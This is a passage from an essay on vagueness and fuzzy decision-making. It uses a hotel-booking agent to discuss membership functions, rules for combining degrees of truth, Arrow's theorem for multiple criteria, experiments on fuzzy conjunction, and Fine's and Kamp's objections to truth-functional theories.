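Most disagreements about membership functions are less troublesome. If all the acceptable functions depend on the same measured level and differ only in where they start and stop falling, they never rank two hotels in opposite orders. At most, one function ranks a pair that another leaves tied. Rooms at 26 dB and 28 dB tie at 1 on a function that starts to fall at 30 dB, but get 0.96 and 0.88 on one that falls in a straight line from 1 at 25 dB to 0 at 50 dB. The room at 26 dB is a best option on both.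 So people who disagree about where "quiet" ends can still agree on which hotel to book, though they may book different ones if they disagree about which noises count.

### A coat that is red to degree 0.322

Marra's *The Problem of Artificial Precision in Theories of Vagueness* (2013) collects several versions of the complaint that degrees of truth are absurdly exact. For instance, the philosopher Rosanna Keefe asks what could settle that her coat is red to degree 0.322 rather than 0.321, and Smith agrees that nothing could.

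Marra argues that the complaint confuses two questions. A logic of degrees determines which conclusions follow from which premises, whatever degrees the premises have. The Czech logician Petr Hájek insisted that assigning degrees to particular statements is not part of the logic. Someone who says that "he is tall" is true to degree 0.7 exactly is adding a very strong assumption from outside logic, since it excludes every other value. "True to at least degree 0.5" is a weaker assumption because it allows a range of values. On this account, logicians can work with degrees without answering Keefe's question, which only someone who assigns an exact value such as 0.7 has to answer.

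An agent with a membership function has assigned an exact number to every room, so Marra's distinction doesn't solve its problem. A more useful reply is that the function is only a model. A road map may show every main road as a red line a millimetre wide, but this doesn't mean that the roads are red or that their width can be worked out from the scale. Similarly, a modeller can say that the order of the degrees represents something about "quiet" but that the third decimal place does not. Smith, by contrast, takes the degrees within each acceptable interpretation to be real.

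The modeller's reply suits an agent that maximizes, because maximizing uses only the order of the degrees. It doesn't suit an agent that stops searching when the possible gain is below 0.01, or one that averages several functions, because both use the distances between degrees, which the modeller calls meaningless.

Even the order of the degrees can be too fine. Rooms at 39.0 dB and 39.1 dB get degrees of 0.700 and 0.697, so a maximizing agent will book the first, although no guest could hear the difference. If the agent instead ignores differences smaller than a decibel, it will treat a room at 39.9 dB as no worse than one at 39 dB, a room at 40.8 dB as no worse than that, and so on up to rooms that nobody would call quiet. If each room is also a pound cheaper than the one before, the agent will accept every exchange and end up in the noisiest room in the series.

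### What to do with a 39 dB room

The problem with maxima matters only if the traveller asked for a maximum. An agent could instead read "book a quiet hotel" as a request for any hotel that is quiet to at least a set degree, such as 0.6. Or it could book only a fully quiet hotel and report failure if it can't find one. The table compares these readings for a room at 39 dB, which is quiet to degree 0.7, and for a town where the only free room is at 57 dB.

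| Reading | The 39 dB room is the quietest one free | A 33 dB room is free as well | Only a 57 dB room is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree available | Book it | Book the 33 dB room | Book the 57 dB room |
| At least 0.6 | Book it | Book either | Report failure |
| Full satisfaction only | Report failure | Report failure | Report failure |

The word for the highest degree available is "quietest", so a traveller who says "quiet" has asked for something else. The last column shows why the difference matters. Its quietest room, at 57 dB, is quiet only to degree 0.1. An agent that books it has maximized the degree of quiet, but "this hotel is quiet" is almost entirely false, and the traveller might have preferred to stay in another town. Requiring full satisfaction is too strict for a tired traveller, who would much rather have the 39 dB room than no room. That requirement suits people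 for whom a nearly quiet room is useless, such as the musician.

The reading with a threshold handles all three situations reasonably well, but somebody has to choose the threshold. One candidate comes from Smith's theory, which, as Williams explains, calls a statement assertion-grade if it is true to at least degree 0.5. On the straight line, an agent that booked any room it could properly call quiet would accept everything up to 45 dB. But Williams also reports that this boundary varies among Smith's acceptable interpretations.

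A fixed threshold also brings back the sharp line that degrees were meant to remove. With a threshold of 0.6, a room at 42 dB passes and a room at 42.1 dB fails, although their degrees hardly differ. Requiring full satisfaction moves the line to 30 dB, where it is no better founded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that twilight separates day from night, but that we are just as uncertain when twilight begins. It is similarly uncertain where "fully quiet" gives way to "almost fully quiet".

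One can defend the sharp threshold on the grounds that the agent either books the room or doesn't, so its behaviour has to change somewhere. The threshold is then a policy about bookings rather than a claim about the meaning of "quiet". This seems right to me, but it gives up the idea that the degrees alone determine what the agent should do. The policy also depends on the numbers used as degrees. If the degrees are squared, the 39 dB room drops from 0.7 to 0.49 and fails the threshold of 0.6, unless the threshold is also lowered to 0.36.

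### Finishing a book that is good enough

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), argue that a person can fully achieve a vague aim without maximizing anything and without a fixed threshold. Their main example is writing a book, where it is vague how good the book has to be and how long it may take. No single minute of work is necessary, so a writer who reads one more newspaper article before going back to her desk will still finish. But if she reads another article every time she would prefer to, she will never write the book.

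They conclude that a vague project gives her one requirement and many permissions. The requirement is that her actions over the whole period, taken together, produce the book in an acceptable way. Each permission applies to a single moment and allows her to work on the book even though she would rather read and one more article would do no harm. She can break the requirement without doing anything irrational at any particular moment. Once she has written an acceptable book without neglecting her other projects too much, she has done what the project required, even if spending less time with the newspaper would have produced a slightly better book.

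Tenenbaum and Raffman use this account to solve Warren Quinn's puzzle about a woman wearing a device that can give her a constant electric shock. The device starts switched off. Each time she turns the dial up one setting she receives $100,000, but she can never turn it down again. She can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so at each one she has a reason to take the money. At the highest settings she is in agony and would give all of it back to return to the start. She is in the same position as the agent that accepts a pound off for each slightly noisier room. Tenenbaum and Raffman say that she has two vague projects, to live relatively free of pain and to make enough money. On their view, these projects together require her to stop somewhere in the middle and permit her to stop at any of several settings, none of which is optimal.

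Some defenders of standard decision theory have tried to find a best setting. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy imagine that the woman first tries the settings in various orders and describes each one. She might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next 96% of the time. They think this shows a difference in expected pain, and that at some setting the difference will outweigh the money. Their method is much like finding a degree of truth by asking one person the same question many times. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she may care only about how she feels now, and that what she would say on other occasions doesn't prove she feels a difference. They add that the puzzle remains even if she can barely feel each step, since most people would accept slightly worse pain for $100,000 but refuse lifelong agony for any amount of money.

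Michael Bratman proposes that she settle on a stopping point in advance, say setting 25, and keep to it. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what would be irrational about going on to 26, if 26 is also acceptable and she prefers it. Similarly, it is hard to see why the agent with a bar at 42 dB must refuse a much cheaper room at 42.1 dB. White (2017) considers both fixing a plan and relying on permissions, and finds each incomplete.

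Tenenbaum and Raffman's account applies less directly to booking a hotel. They distinguish vague projects from single acts whose success is vague. Someone who wants to give free hair-growth products to all and only bald people has a vague aim, but could in principle achieve it by pressing one button. Booking one of three hotels is also a single act, so their account doesn't determine which hotel to choose. Searching for a hotel is more like writing a book. Looking at one more room is never necessary, but an agent that always looks at one more never books anything. Their account avoids this by permitting the agent to stop once it has found an acceptable room, even if there is no quietest one.

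A blog post, *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), expresses doubt that people have such aims at all. It calls the goal of reaching some vague level of sufficiency strange, and describes our interest in avoiding pain as graded rather than vague. If our interest in avoiding noise is also graded, the traveller always wants less noise and isn't aiming for an "acceptable" level. I think this is convincing about pain but less so about a room to sleep in, because many people stop caring about noise well before it reaches zero.

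### Elson's shepherd

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016), distinguishes two kinds of desire. A binary desire, such as the desire for a restful night, is either satisfied or not, even if it is vague which. An essentially comparative desire is for more of something, or less of it, with no point at which one has enough. He thinks that people with either kind of desire can maximize in the ordinary way, and that Tenenbaum and Raffman's permissions are unnecessary.

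Elson takes his example of a binary desire from Richard Tuck. A shepherd wants to build a cairn, a heap of stones that will guide him in the hills, before nightfall. One stone can't turn a pile into a cairn, so he always seems to do better by waiting, and he never begins. Elson first considers a precise version, in which a cairn needs exactly 15 stones and is worth 200 units of utility. Moving each stone takes half an hour and loses the shepherd 4 units, because he misses an episode of his favourite television programme. With ten hours of daylight left, maximizing gives the right answer, which is to watch television for two and a half hours and then build, for a net 200 − 60 = 140 units.

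In the original case, "cairn" is vague. But the claim that the shepherd always does better by waiting amounts to the claim that taking one stone from a cairn always leaves a cairn, which is a sorites premise. On most theories of vagueness that premise is false, so his utility peaks somewhere, although it may be indeterminate or impossible to know where. Elson treats the woman with the dial the same way. In his illustration, money is worth 5 units per setting, while the badness of the pain grows by about a third with each setting. Her total is then about 31.9 at setting 9, 32.5 at setting 10 and 31.7 at setting 11, so she should stop at 10. If her preferences are vague, the peak becomes a range of settings, each a borderline case of the best one, and she should pick any setting in that range.

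Degree theorists, who hold that no single step in the sorites is simply false, can reach much the same result. Suppose a pile is worth 200 units times the degree to which it is a cairn. On one acceptable membership function, that degree rises evenly from 0 at 5 stones to 1 at 15. Each stone from the sixth to the fifteenth adds 20 units and takes away 4, so the best pile has 15 stones. On another acceptable function, the degree reaches 1 at 10 stones, and the best pile has 10. On functions between these, the best pile has from 10 to 15 stones. Elson's zone then consists of the piles that are best on at least one acceptable function.

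This answers the claim that nothing can be optimal when an aim is vague. Whether a person must aim for the optimum is a separate question, but the two sides are closer on it than they first appear. Elson thinks a shepherd who piles up 20 stones has plainly made a mistake. Tenenbaum and Raffman are inclined to think it is also irrational to do far more than a project needs and never do what one would enjoy more, but they say that nothing in their account commits them to this.

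An agent that books hotels can apply Elson's distinction before it considers degrees. If the traveller wants a room quiet enough to sleep in, her desire is binary and vague, and a function that levels off at 1 represents it well. If she always wants less noise, her desire is comparative, and the agent should minimize decibels.

Elson also offers a rule for choosing when the best option is indeterminate. A person should make it indeterminate whether she maximizes rather than definitely fail to maximize. Of the four hotels, the rule allows the Juniper and the Larch, each of which is best on one function, and excludes the Maple, which is best on neither. But the Larch may be quiet only to degree 0.3, while the Maple is quiet to at least 0.6 on both functions. Elson admits that his rule has exceptions of this kind. For example, a sure 80 units is better than an option that yields either 100 units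 or 10, where it is indeterminate which. Preferring the Maple to the Larch for this reason means treating the drop from 0.6 to 0.3 as more serious than the drop from 0.9 to 0.8, which we cannot infer from the order of the degrees alone.

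## Combining several conditions into one degree

A traveller wants a quiet hotel near the station. Alder is quiet to degree 0.9 and near to degree 0.5, while Birch is both quiet and near to degree 0.6. Alder is quieter but Birch is nearer, so ranking the hotels on each condition no longer determines which one to book. The agent needs a combining rule, which turns each hotel's two degrees into one.

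### Goals and constraints treated alike

In ordinary optimization, constraints rule options out and an objective ranks the options that remain, as when a buyer looks for the fastest car that costs at most £10,000. Bellman and Zadeh (1970), in *Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment*, considered constraints that are vague, such as "The cost of A should not be substantially higher than α", where α is a fixed sum. This constraint doesn't divide the cars into permitted and forbidden ones. It gives each car a degree, as a vague goal does, so Bellman and Zadeh treated goals and constraints alike. If *G*(*x*) is the degree to which option *x* achieves the goal and *C*(*x*) the degree to which it respects the constraint, the combined degree is

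*D*(*x*) = min(*G*(*x*), *C*(*x*))

and the agent picks the option for which *D*(*x*) is highest. With more goals and constraints, *D*(*x*) is the lowest of all their degrees.

*Fuzzy Dynamic Programming* (Kacprzyk, 2002) illustrates the rule by choosing a number that should be about 6 but also much more than 6. Its membership function for "about 6" is 1 from 5 to 7 and falls in a straight line to 0 at 2 and at 10. Suppose that "much more than 6" rises in a straight line from 0 at 6 to 1 at 12. The number 8 is then about 6 to degree 0.67 and much more than 6 to degree 0.33, so its combined degree is 0.33. For 9 the degrees are 0.33 and 0.5, and the combined degree is again 0.33. The best choice is 8⅔, where the two lines cross at 0.44. Kacprzyk notes that a best degree below 1 is a sign that the goal and the constraint conflict.

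Luhandjula (1989), in *Fuzzy Optimization*, describes methods that keep the degrees separate by setting a minimum degree for each constraint and then maximizing the degree of the goal. Suppose an agent books the quietest hotel that is near to at least some minimum degree. It books Alder if the minimum is 0.5 and Birch if it is 0.55. The agent never has to compare a degree of "near" with a degree of "quiet", but a small change in the minimum changes the booking here.

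### Four combining rules

Bellman and Zadeh's minimum is only one way to combine degrees. Kacprzyk allows a weighted average or any other suitable operation in its place. For two degrees *a* and *b*, the usual candidates are

- the minimum, min(*a*, *b*)
- the product, *ab*
- the Łukasiewicz rule, max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)
- the mean, (*a* + *b*)/2

The Łukasiewicz rule adds the amounts by which the two degrees fall short of 1 and subtracts the total from 1, or gives 0 if the total is more than 1. If a hotel is quiet to degree 0.9 and near to degree 0.5, it falls short by 0.1 and 0.5, so it is both quiet and near to degree 0.4.

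Logicians who want a rule for "and" usually require four things of it. The order of the two degrees must not matter. With three conditions, it must not matter which two the agent combines first. Raising either degree must never lower the result. Combining any degree *a* with 1 must give *a*, because a fully met condition should not lower the result. A rule that meets all four requirements is called a triangular norm, or t-norm.

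The minimum, the product and the Łukasiewicz rule are t-norms, but the mean is not. The mean of 0.4 and 1 is 0.7, whereas a t-norm would give 0.4. The mean of 0 and 1 is 0.5, so a hotel beside the station that is not at all quiet would count as "quiet and near" to degree 0.5. Averaging degrees two at a time also makes the result depend on their order. Averaging 1 with 1 and the result with 0 gives 0.5, while averaging 1 with 0 and the result with 1 gives 0.75.

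No t-norm can give more than the lower of its two degrees. Raising *b* to 1 cannot lower the result and makes it equal to *a*, so the original result was at most *a*. By the same argument, it was at most *b*. The minimum is therefore the largest t-norm. Klement and colleagues (2004) add that it is the only one that always gives *a* when it combines *a* with itself. If the traveller asks for a hotel that is "quiet, peaceful and near the station", and the first two words mean the same to her, an agent that takes the minimum can ignore the repetition, while one that multiplies would count noise twice.

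The four rules give the hotels these degrees:

| Hotel | Quiet | Near | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Birch | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Cedar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

Birch wins under the minimum and Alder under the other three. The difference is whether Alder's quiet rooms can compensate for its longer walk. Under the minimum they can't, because only the weaker condition counts, so Alder's degree would stay at 0.5 even if its rooms were silent. Alder therefore ties with Cedar, although Cedar is noisier and no nearer. If Birch is full, the agent needs an extra step to choose between them, such as comparing their higher degrees.

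Under the mean, a hotel can compensate even for a complete failure on one condition. Under the product, it can compensate for a low degree but not for a degree of 0, since anything times 0 is 0. For example, Alder's advantage in quietness outweighs Birch's in nearness. Zimmermann's textbook *Fuzzy Set Theory and Its Applications* (2001) classes the product with the minimum as a rule without compensation, because neither gives more than the lowest degree. That is correct about the size of the result, but it can mislead someone choosing between options.

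When the two degrees add up to more than 1, the Łukasiewicz rule ranks hotels in the same order as the mean, because both depend only on the sum. Otherwise the rule gives 0, so a hotel with degree 0.4 for both "quiet" and "near" ties with one that has 0.2 for both, even though the first is quieter and nearer.

The rules differ more as an instruction includes more conditions. Suppose a traveller lists five conditions and a hotel meets each to degree 0.8. Its combined degree is 0.8 under the minimum and the mean, about 0.33 under the product, and 0 under the Łukasiewicz rule, because five shortfalls of 0.2 add up to 1. Luhandjula calls t-norms "ultra conservative" for their low results. An agent with a fixed threshold of 0.6 would book this hotel under the minimum or the mean but report failure under the other two rules, so how strict a threshold is depends on the combining rule and the number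 of conditions.

### What a weight does

The traveller may care more about noise than about the walk. With a weighted mean, the agent multiplies the degree of "quiet" by a weight *w* and the degree of "near" by 1 − *w*, and adds the results. Alder gets 0.5 + 0.4*w* and Birch gets 0.6 whatever the weight, so Alder scores higher if *w* is more than 0.25. Graders often use the same method to mark an answer against a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. With a weighted product, the agent raises the degrees to the powers *w* and 1 − *w* and multiplies the results, and Alder scores higher if *w* is more than about 0.31.

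A weight means little without the membership functions it goes with. On the straight lines that produced these degrees, 100 m of extra walking lowers "near" by 0.1, and 3 dB of extra noise lowers "quiet" by 0.1. Under equal weights, the agent therefore treats 100 m as worth 3 dB. If the line for "near" instead falls from 1 at 100 m to 0 at 2,100 m, which is just as reasonable for a traveller with good shoes, 100 m is worth only 1.5 dB, even though the weights are the same. It is safer to ask the traveller how much farther she would walk for a quieter room and choose the weights to fit her answer.

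Weighting the minimum takes more care. If the agent multiplied nearness by a small weight such as 0.3, Alder's 0.5 would become 0.15 and Birch's 0.6 would become 0.18. Nearness would then be the lowest degree at both hotels, so the condition meant to matter less would determine the choice. One remedy is to raise the degrees of the less important condition to a power below 1, which moves them towards 1. With the power ½, nearness becomes 0.71 for Alder and 0.77 for Birch. The minimum is now 0.71 for Alder and 0.6 for Birch, so Alder wins. But this means that taking the square root of every degree of "near" has changed the choice, although this kind of relabelling made no difference when there was only one condition.

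### Two relabellings

With two conditions, relabelling can change the choice even if it keeps the order of the degrees. Suppose first that 0.5 becomes 0.1 on both scales, while 0.6 and 0.9 stay the same. Alder is now quiet to degree 0.9 and near to degree 0.1, and Cedar has 0.1 on both. Birch still has a mean of 0.6 and a product of 0.36, but Alder's mean drops to 0.5 and its product to 0.09. Under the Łukasiewicz rule Birch has 0.2 and Alder 0, so Birch ranks above Alder under all three rules.

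Suppose we return to the original degrees and change only the nearness scale, using the more generous line that ends at 2,100 m. The degree for the 700 m walk rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the degree for the 600 m walk rises from 0.6 to 0.75. Alder's minimum rises to 0.7, while Birch's remains 0.6 because its degree of quietness is still 0.6.

| Rule | Winner on the original degrees | Both scales relabelled | Nearness relabelled |
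|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Birch | Birch | Alder |
| Product | Alder | Birch | Alder |
| Łukasiewicz | Alder | Birch | Alder |
| Mean | Alder | Birch | Alder |

The hotels' locations and ventilation stay the same throughout, and so does the order of the hotels on each condition. The winner therefore depends on some other property of the numbers, and each rule relies on a different property.

Taking the minimum requires comparing degrees of truth across the two scales. Birch beats Alder because "Alder is near" is less true than "Birch is quiet". Applying the same order-preserving relabelling to both scales keeps this comparison intact, so the first relabelling does not change the result. Relabelling only the nearness scale can reverse the comparison.

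Ranking options by the mean depends on comparing the sizes of differences between degrees. Alder wins on the original degrees because its lead of 0.3 in quietness is larger than Birch's lead of 0.1 in nearness. It would still win if someone added 0.05 to every degree of "near", or halved all the degrees on both scales. The same goes for the Łukasiewicz rule, provided that pairs of degrees that add up to 1 still do so afterwards, since the rule gives 0 to pairs that add up to less than 1.

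The product depends on ratios. Alder ranks higher because it is 1.5 times as quiet as Birch, while Birch is only 1.2 times as near as Alder. Multiplying all the degrees of "near" by one positive number, and all the degrees of "quiet" by another, doesn't change the ranking. So the product makes sense only if 0 is a genuine zero and it is meaningful to call one hotel 1.5 times as quiet as another.

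### Arrow's theorem for hotels

An agent might hope to avoid all these comparisons with a rule that uses only the order of the hotels on each condition. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no acceptable rule of that kind exists when there are three or more options. His theorem was about combining the preferences of voters. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied it to scientists who choose between theories by criteria such as simplicity and accuracy. He treats each criterion as an individual who ranks the theories, and "quiet" and "near" can rank hotels in the same way. Arrow's conditions then come out as follows:

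- The rule must give a ranking of the hotels whatever their order on each condition.
- If one hotel is better than another on every condition, it must come out higher overall.
- The overall order of two hotels must depend only on how each condition orders those two, whatever other hotels are available.
- No condition may be a dictator, which means that a hotel doesn't automatically come out higher whenever it is better on that condition.

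These requirements conflict even when there are only two conditions. Suppose X is quieter than Y, Y is nearer than X, and the rule puts X above Y. By the third requirement, it must do so in every such case, whatever other hotels are available. Now add a hotel Z, and let the order be X, Y, Z for quietness and Y, Z, X for nearness. X is above Y, and Y is above Z because it is better on both conditions, so X must be above Z. But Z is nearer than X, so the rule must put X above Z whenever X is quieter and Z is nearer. Repeating this step with other pairs shows that quietness decides every conflict, which makes it a dictator. If the rule had put Y above X, the same argument would have made nearness the dictator.

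Some familiar rules use only the order and break the third requirement. One such rule gives two points to the best of three hotels on each condition, one to the second and none to the last, and tied hotels share their points. Birch gets 1 for quietness and 2 for nearness, while Alder gets 2 and 0.5, so Birch wins by 3 to 2.5. If Cedar closes and the agent scores the remaining two hotels in the same way, with one point for the better, Alder and Birch tie. Birch's win therefore depended on including Cedar, even though nobody wanted to stay there.

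Okasha also considers accepting a dictator and using the other criteria only to break ties. An empiricist, for example, might rank theories by how well they fit the data and consider simplicity only when two theories fit equally well. Okasha objects that data contain noise, so a theory that fits them slightly better may not be a better theory. The same objection applies to an agent that puts quietness first, which would send the traveller a kilometre farther from the station for a room that measured a tenth of a decibel quieter.

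Arrow used only each individual's ranking of the options, and the economist Amartya Sen asked what happens if one allows more information. He replaced each ranking with a function that gives every option a number, and specified which facts about the numbers count. As Okasha explains, the impossibility remains if each individual's differences are measured on a separate scale. For the hotels, it isn't enough to know that Alder's lead over Birch in quietness is three times Birch's lead over Cedar. The impossibility disappears if the scale has meaningful differences and also allows comparisons between individuals. It also disappears if proportions are meaningful on separate scales and the numbers are never negative, and the product suits this case.

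Kevin Roberts showed in 1980 that the permitted comparisons leave few rules to choose from. He kept counterparts of Arrow's first three requirements and let the numbers take any value. If one can compare differences between individuals but not levels, the ranking must follow a weighted sum wherever the sums differ. If one can compare only levels, and the rule must treat all individuals alike, the ranking must follow whoever is in a fixed position, such as the worst off. For hotels, these rules correspond to the weighted mean and the minimum. Degrees lie between 0 and 1, so his results don't carry over automatically. But Okasha proves that Arrow's impossibility still holds for probabilities, which have the same bounds, if only their order counts.

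His example of a rule that works is the Bayesian one, which ranks theories by multiplying each theory's probability before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. This has the same form as the product rule for two conditions. But its inputs are probabilities, whose actual values have a meaning, and Bayesians have separate arguments for multiplying them. Someone who multiplies degrees of "quiet" and "near" would need to explain what the values mean and why they should be multiplied.

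Michael Morreau and Jacob Stegenga criticized Okasha's argument, and he answered them in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*. One objection in this debate is that criteria such as simplicity can order a given set of theories in only a few ways, so a rule need not handle every conceivable order. That seems right for a single booking. Alder is quieter than Birch, so a rule that would fail if Alder were noisier does the traveller no harm. But an agent that books hotels in a different town every week will encounter many orders, so Arrow's first requirement is reasonable for it.

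Removing the impossibility still leaves several possible rules. If the degrees are fully comparable, the minimum, the product and the mean all meet counterparts of Arrow's requirements, but they don't all rank Alder and Birch the same way. Okasha thinks the same is true in science, where enough information leads back to the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn's view that there are many acceptable ways to weigh the criteria and no neutral way to choose between them.

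*Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem 2026) has scientists grade each theory on each criterion in words instead of numbers. It combines the grades by Majority Judgment, a voting method that compares options by their middle grade. If "good" means the same for nearness as for quietness, this method compares levels without measuring the distances between grades. With an even number of grades, Majority Judgment takes the lower of the two middle grades, so for two conditions it first compares hotels by their lower grade. With three conditions, it first compares them by the second-highest grade, which is "excellent" for a hotel graded "excellent" for quiet, "excellent" for nearness and "terrible" for cleanliness.

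### Do 0 and 1 make the scales comparable?

Both scales run from 0 to 1, but these shared endpoints would make the degrees between them comparable only if differences on each scale were already meaningful, as they are on a temperature scale. Two thermometers with evenly spaced marks agree everywhere once they agree on the freezing and boiling points of water. Zimmermann says that calculations with degrees usually need at least a scale of this kind, and he rejects the view that only the order of the degrees matters.

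If people's judgments establish only the order, though, fixing the endpoints does not determine the degrees between them. Taking square roots leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, but applying them to nearness alone made Alder win under the minimum. The lines that end at 1,200 m and 2,100 m also both run from 1 to 0, and they lead to different bookings.

A degree theorist can reply that truth is the same thing whether the statement is about noise or distance, so "Alder is near" either is or isn't less true than "Birch is quiet". That makes the comparison intelligible but doesn't determine the result, and on Smith's view the answer can vary between acceptable interpretations. Under the minimum, the choice between Alder and Birch depends on this one comparison, so an agent could at least show people the 700 m walk, play them the 42 dB room, and ask which fits its description better.

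Even if we can compare how true two conditions are, it doesn't follow that they matter equally, either. If a hotel isn't near at all, the traveller has to pay for a taxi, but if it isn't quiet at all, she loses a night's sleep. Okasha makes a related point when he warns that calling a comparison "meaningful", in the technical sense, means only that the permitted relabellings leave it unchanged, not that anyone has a reason to make it.

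Taking the endpoints from the available options can distort the agent's choice. Kacprzyk mentions that one can turn an ordinary score into a membership function by dividing it by the highest score that any option achieves. If the agent treats the degrees of the three hotels as such scores, it divides quietness by 0.9 and nearness by 0.6, so Alder gets 1 and 0.83, and Birch gets 0.67 and 1. The minimum then favours Alder, by 0.83 to 0.67. Now suppose a fourth hotel, the Rowan, opens right beside the station and is unbearably noisy, with degree 1 for nearness and 0 for quietness. The highest degree of nearness is now 1, so Alder's nearness falls back to 0.5 and Birch's to 0.6. These are now their minimums, so the agent switches to Birch because a hotel has opened that it would never book. The product avoids this reversal, since dividing all the degrees on a scale by the same number doesn't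 affect the ranking by product. Degrees with fixed endpoints, such as 30 dB and 60 dB, avoid it under every rule.

### Metallic containers and bank loans

If we can't choose a rule from the numbers alone, perhaps we can choose one from how people combine conditions in practice. Thole, Zimmermann and Zysno (1979), in *On the suitability of minimum and product operators*, tested the minimum and the product on sixty students in Aachen, all native German speakers. The students judged how far each of twenty objects was a metallic object, a container and a metallic container (a single compound word in German). The researchers interviewed each student twice, about three days apart, to minimize the influence of memory on the answers. They chose categories that were unrelated to each other and equally important to the combined one. Because students might space their answers unevenly, the researchers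 treated the percentages they gave only as ranks and computed the degrees from these by a standard scaling method.

For five of the objects, the table compares the students' degrees for the combined category with the predictions of three rules. The test did not include the mean, but it is easy to calculate from the degrees in Zimmermann's textbook.

| Object | Metallic | Container | Metallic container | Minimum | Product | Mean |
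|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nail | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Wine barrel | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Fridge | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Baking tin | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Bathtub | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Over all twenty objects, the minimum was too low by 0.052 on average and the product by 0.134. Both errors were too large to attribute to chance, and the researchers rejected both rules, though they preferred the minimum if one of them had to be used. The direction of the errors is more informative than their size, because no t-norm can give a result above the lower of the two separate degrees, and the students' degree for the combined category was above it for fifteen of the twenty objects. Replacing the product with another t-norm would therefore not have helped. The mean does well on the bathtub, but it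 gives a nail a degree of one half as a metallic container.

Zimmermann concluded that people combine degrees with some compensation, though not as much as the mean allows. In 1980 he and Zysno compared several rules that permit this. They kept the words "and" and "or" out of the task so that people would combine the degrees in their own way. The best rule was one they called the gamma operator, which for two degrees is

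(*ab*)^(1−γ) × (1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))^γ

The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the amount of compensation. When γ = 0 the rule is the product, and when γ = 1 it is a rule for "or", under which one high degree is enough for a high result. With γ = 0.5, Alder gets 0.65, Birch 0.55 and Cedar 0.43. Alder scores higher than Birch at every value of γ, because it does so at both γ = 0 and γ = 1.

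A rule with an adjustable number will fit better than one without. Matching the students' degrees exactly would require a γ of about 0.19 for the wine barrel and about 0.58 for the bathtub. If γ varies this much between objects in one experiment, we can't use it to infer how much compensation between noise and distance a traveller would accept.

Zimmermann and Zysno tried the rule on a practical decision in 1983. With the help of 18 credit clerks, they broke creditworthiness down into a hierarchy of criteria, from property and income to economic thinking, and prepared files on fifty fictitious people who each wanted to borrow 8,000 marks. They checked how well various rules predicted the clerks' judgments on the broader criteria from their judgments on the narrower ones. These rules included the minimum, the maximum and a weighted geometric mean. The geometric mean failed badly in predicting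 an applicant's security from real estate and other property. The gamma operator, with weights for the criteria and a separate γ for each level of the hierarchy, predicted best. But Zimmermann acknowledges that they estimated γ from the same data and had no theory of what it should be. The study therefore shows that the rule can describe these clerks' judgments, but not whether it could have predicted those of other clerks.

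The bank employees also decided whether they would grant each loan. Depending on the applicant, between 0 and 45 of them would have done so, with every degree of disagreement in between. A single formula for the average clerk therefore hides differences between people, as an average hotel rating does. Describing how clerks trade off property against income also doesn't establish that they do it well, or that a traveller would want an agent to treat noise and distance the same way.

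Two objects from the first experiment raise doubts about every rule so far, whatever its adjustable numbers. The students rated a shovel as metallic to degree 0.33 and as a container to degree 0.24, and they rated a garden swing 0.32 and 0.21. Any of the rules would give these objects nearly the same combined degree, but the students rated the shovel as a metallic container to degree 0.30 and the swing to degree 0.14. Measurement error may explain the gap. Or the degree to which something is a metallic container may depend on more than the degrees to which it is metallic and a container, in which case no combining rule can be right.

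## Whether the degree of a whole depends only on its parts

The ratings of the shovel and the garden swing are weak evidence against truth-functional theories, in which a compound statement's degree of truth depends only on the degrees of its parts. A stronger argument against these theories does not rely on ratings.

### A patch between red and orange

Suppose a patch of paint is halfway between red and orange, so that "it is red" and "it is orange" are both true to degree 0.5. "It is red and it is red" only repeats the first statement, so it should also be true to degree 0.5. "It is red and it is orange" seems plainly false, or true to degree 0, because each colour excludes the other. But the parts of both combined statements are true to degree 0.5, so a truth-functional rule must give both combined statements the same degree.

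Fine presented this argument in 1975 with a blob on the border between pink and red. He first used it against theories with one middle value, then extended it to theories with many, including degrees of truth. It also works for other connectives. "The blob is pink or red" seems true, since those are the only colours the blob could be, while "the blob is pink or pink" is no truer than "the blob is pink". Fine called such a link between borderline statements a penumbral connection. The boundaries of "pink" and "red" move together, so anyone who counts the blob as red also decides that it isn't pink.

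He adds that the blob might also be a borderline case of "small". We could make "pink" and "small" more precise so that the blob is clearly both, but no way of making "pink" and "red" more precise would make it clearly both. So "pink and small" should be indefinite, while "pink and red" is false. This comparison is harder to dismiss than the one with "red and red", because nobody says "red and red". The table applies the comparison to the patch, assuming that the patch is also small to degree 0.5.

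| Statement about the patch | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz | What seems right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and red | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red and orange | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Red and small | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | More than 0 |

Fine compares truth-functional theories to an attempt to explain possibility with only three values: necessary, impossible and contingent. "It will rain tomorrow", "it will stay dry tomorrow" and "the train will be late" are all contingent. The first can be true together with the third but not with the second, and you can't tell this from their values alone.

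### Apples that are not apples

Hans Kamp, also in 1975, made the same objection with a statement and its negation. On the usual rule, the degree of "he is not tall" is 1 minus the degree of "he is tall". If a man is tall to degree 0.5, he is also not tall to degree 0.5, so "he is tall and tall" must get the same degree as "he is tall and not tall". Kamp held that the first should get 0.5 and the second, a contradiction, should get 0.

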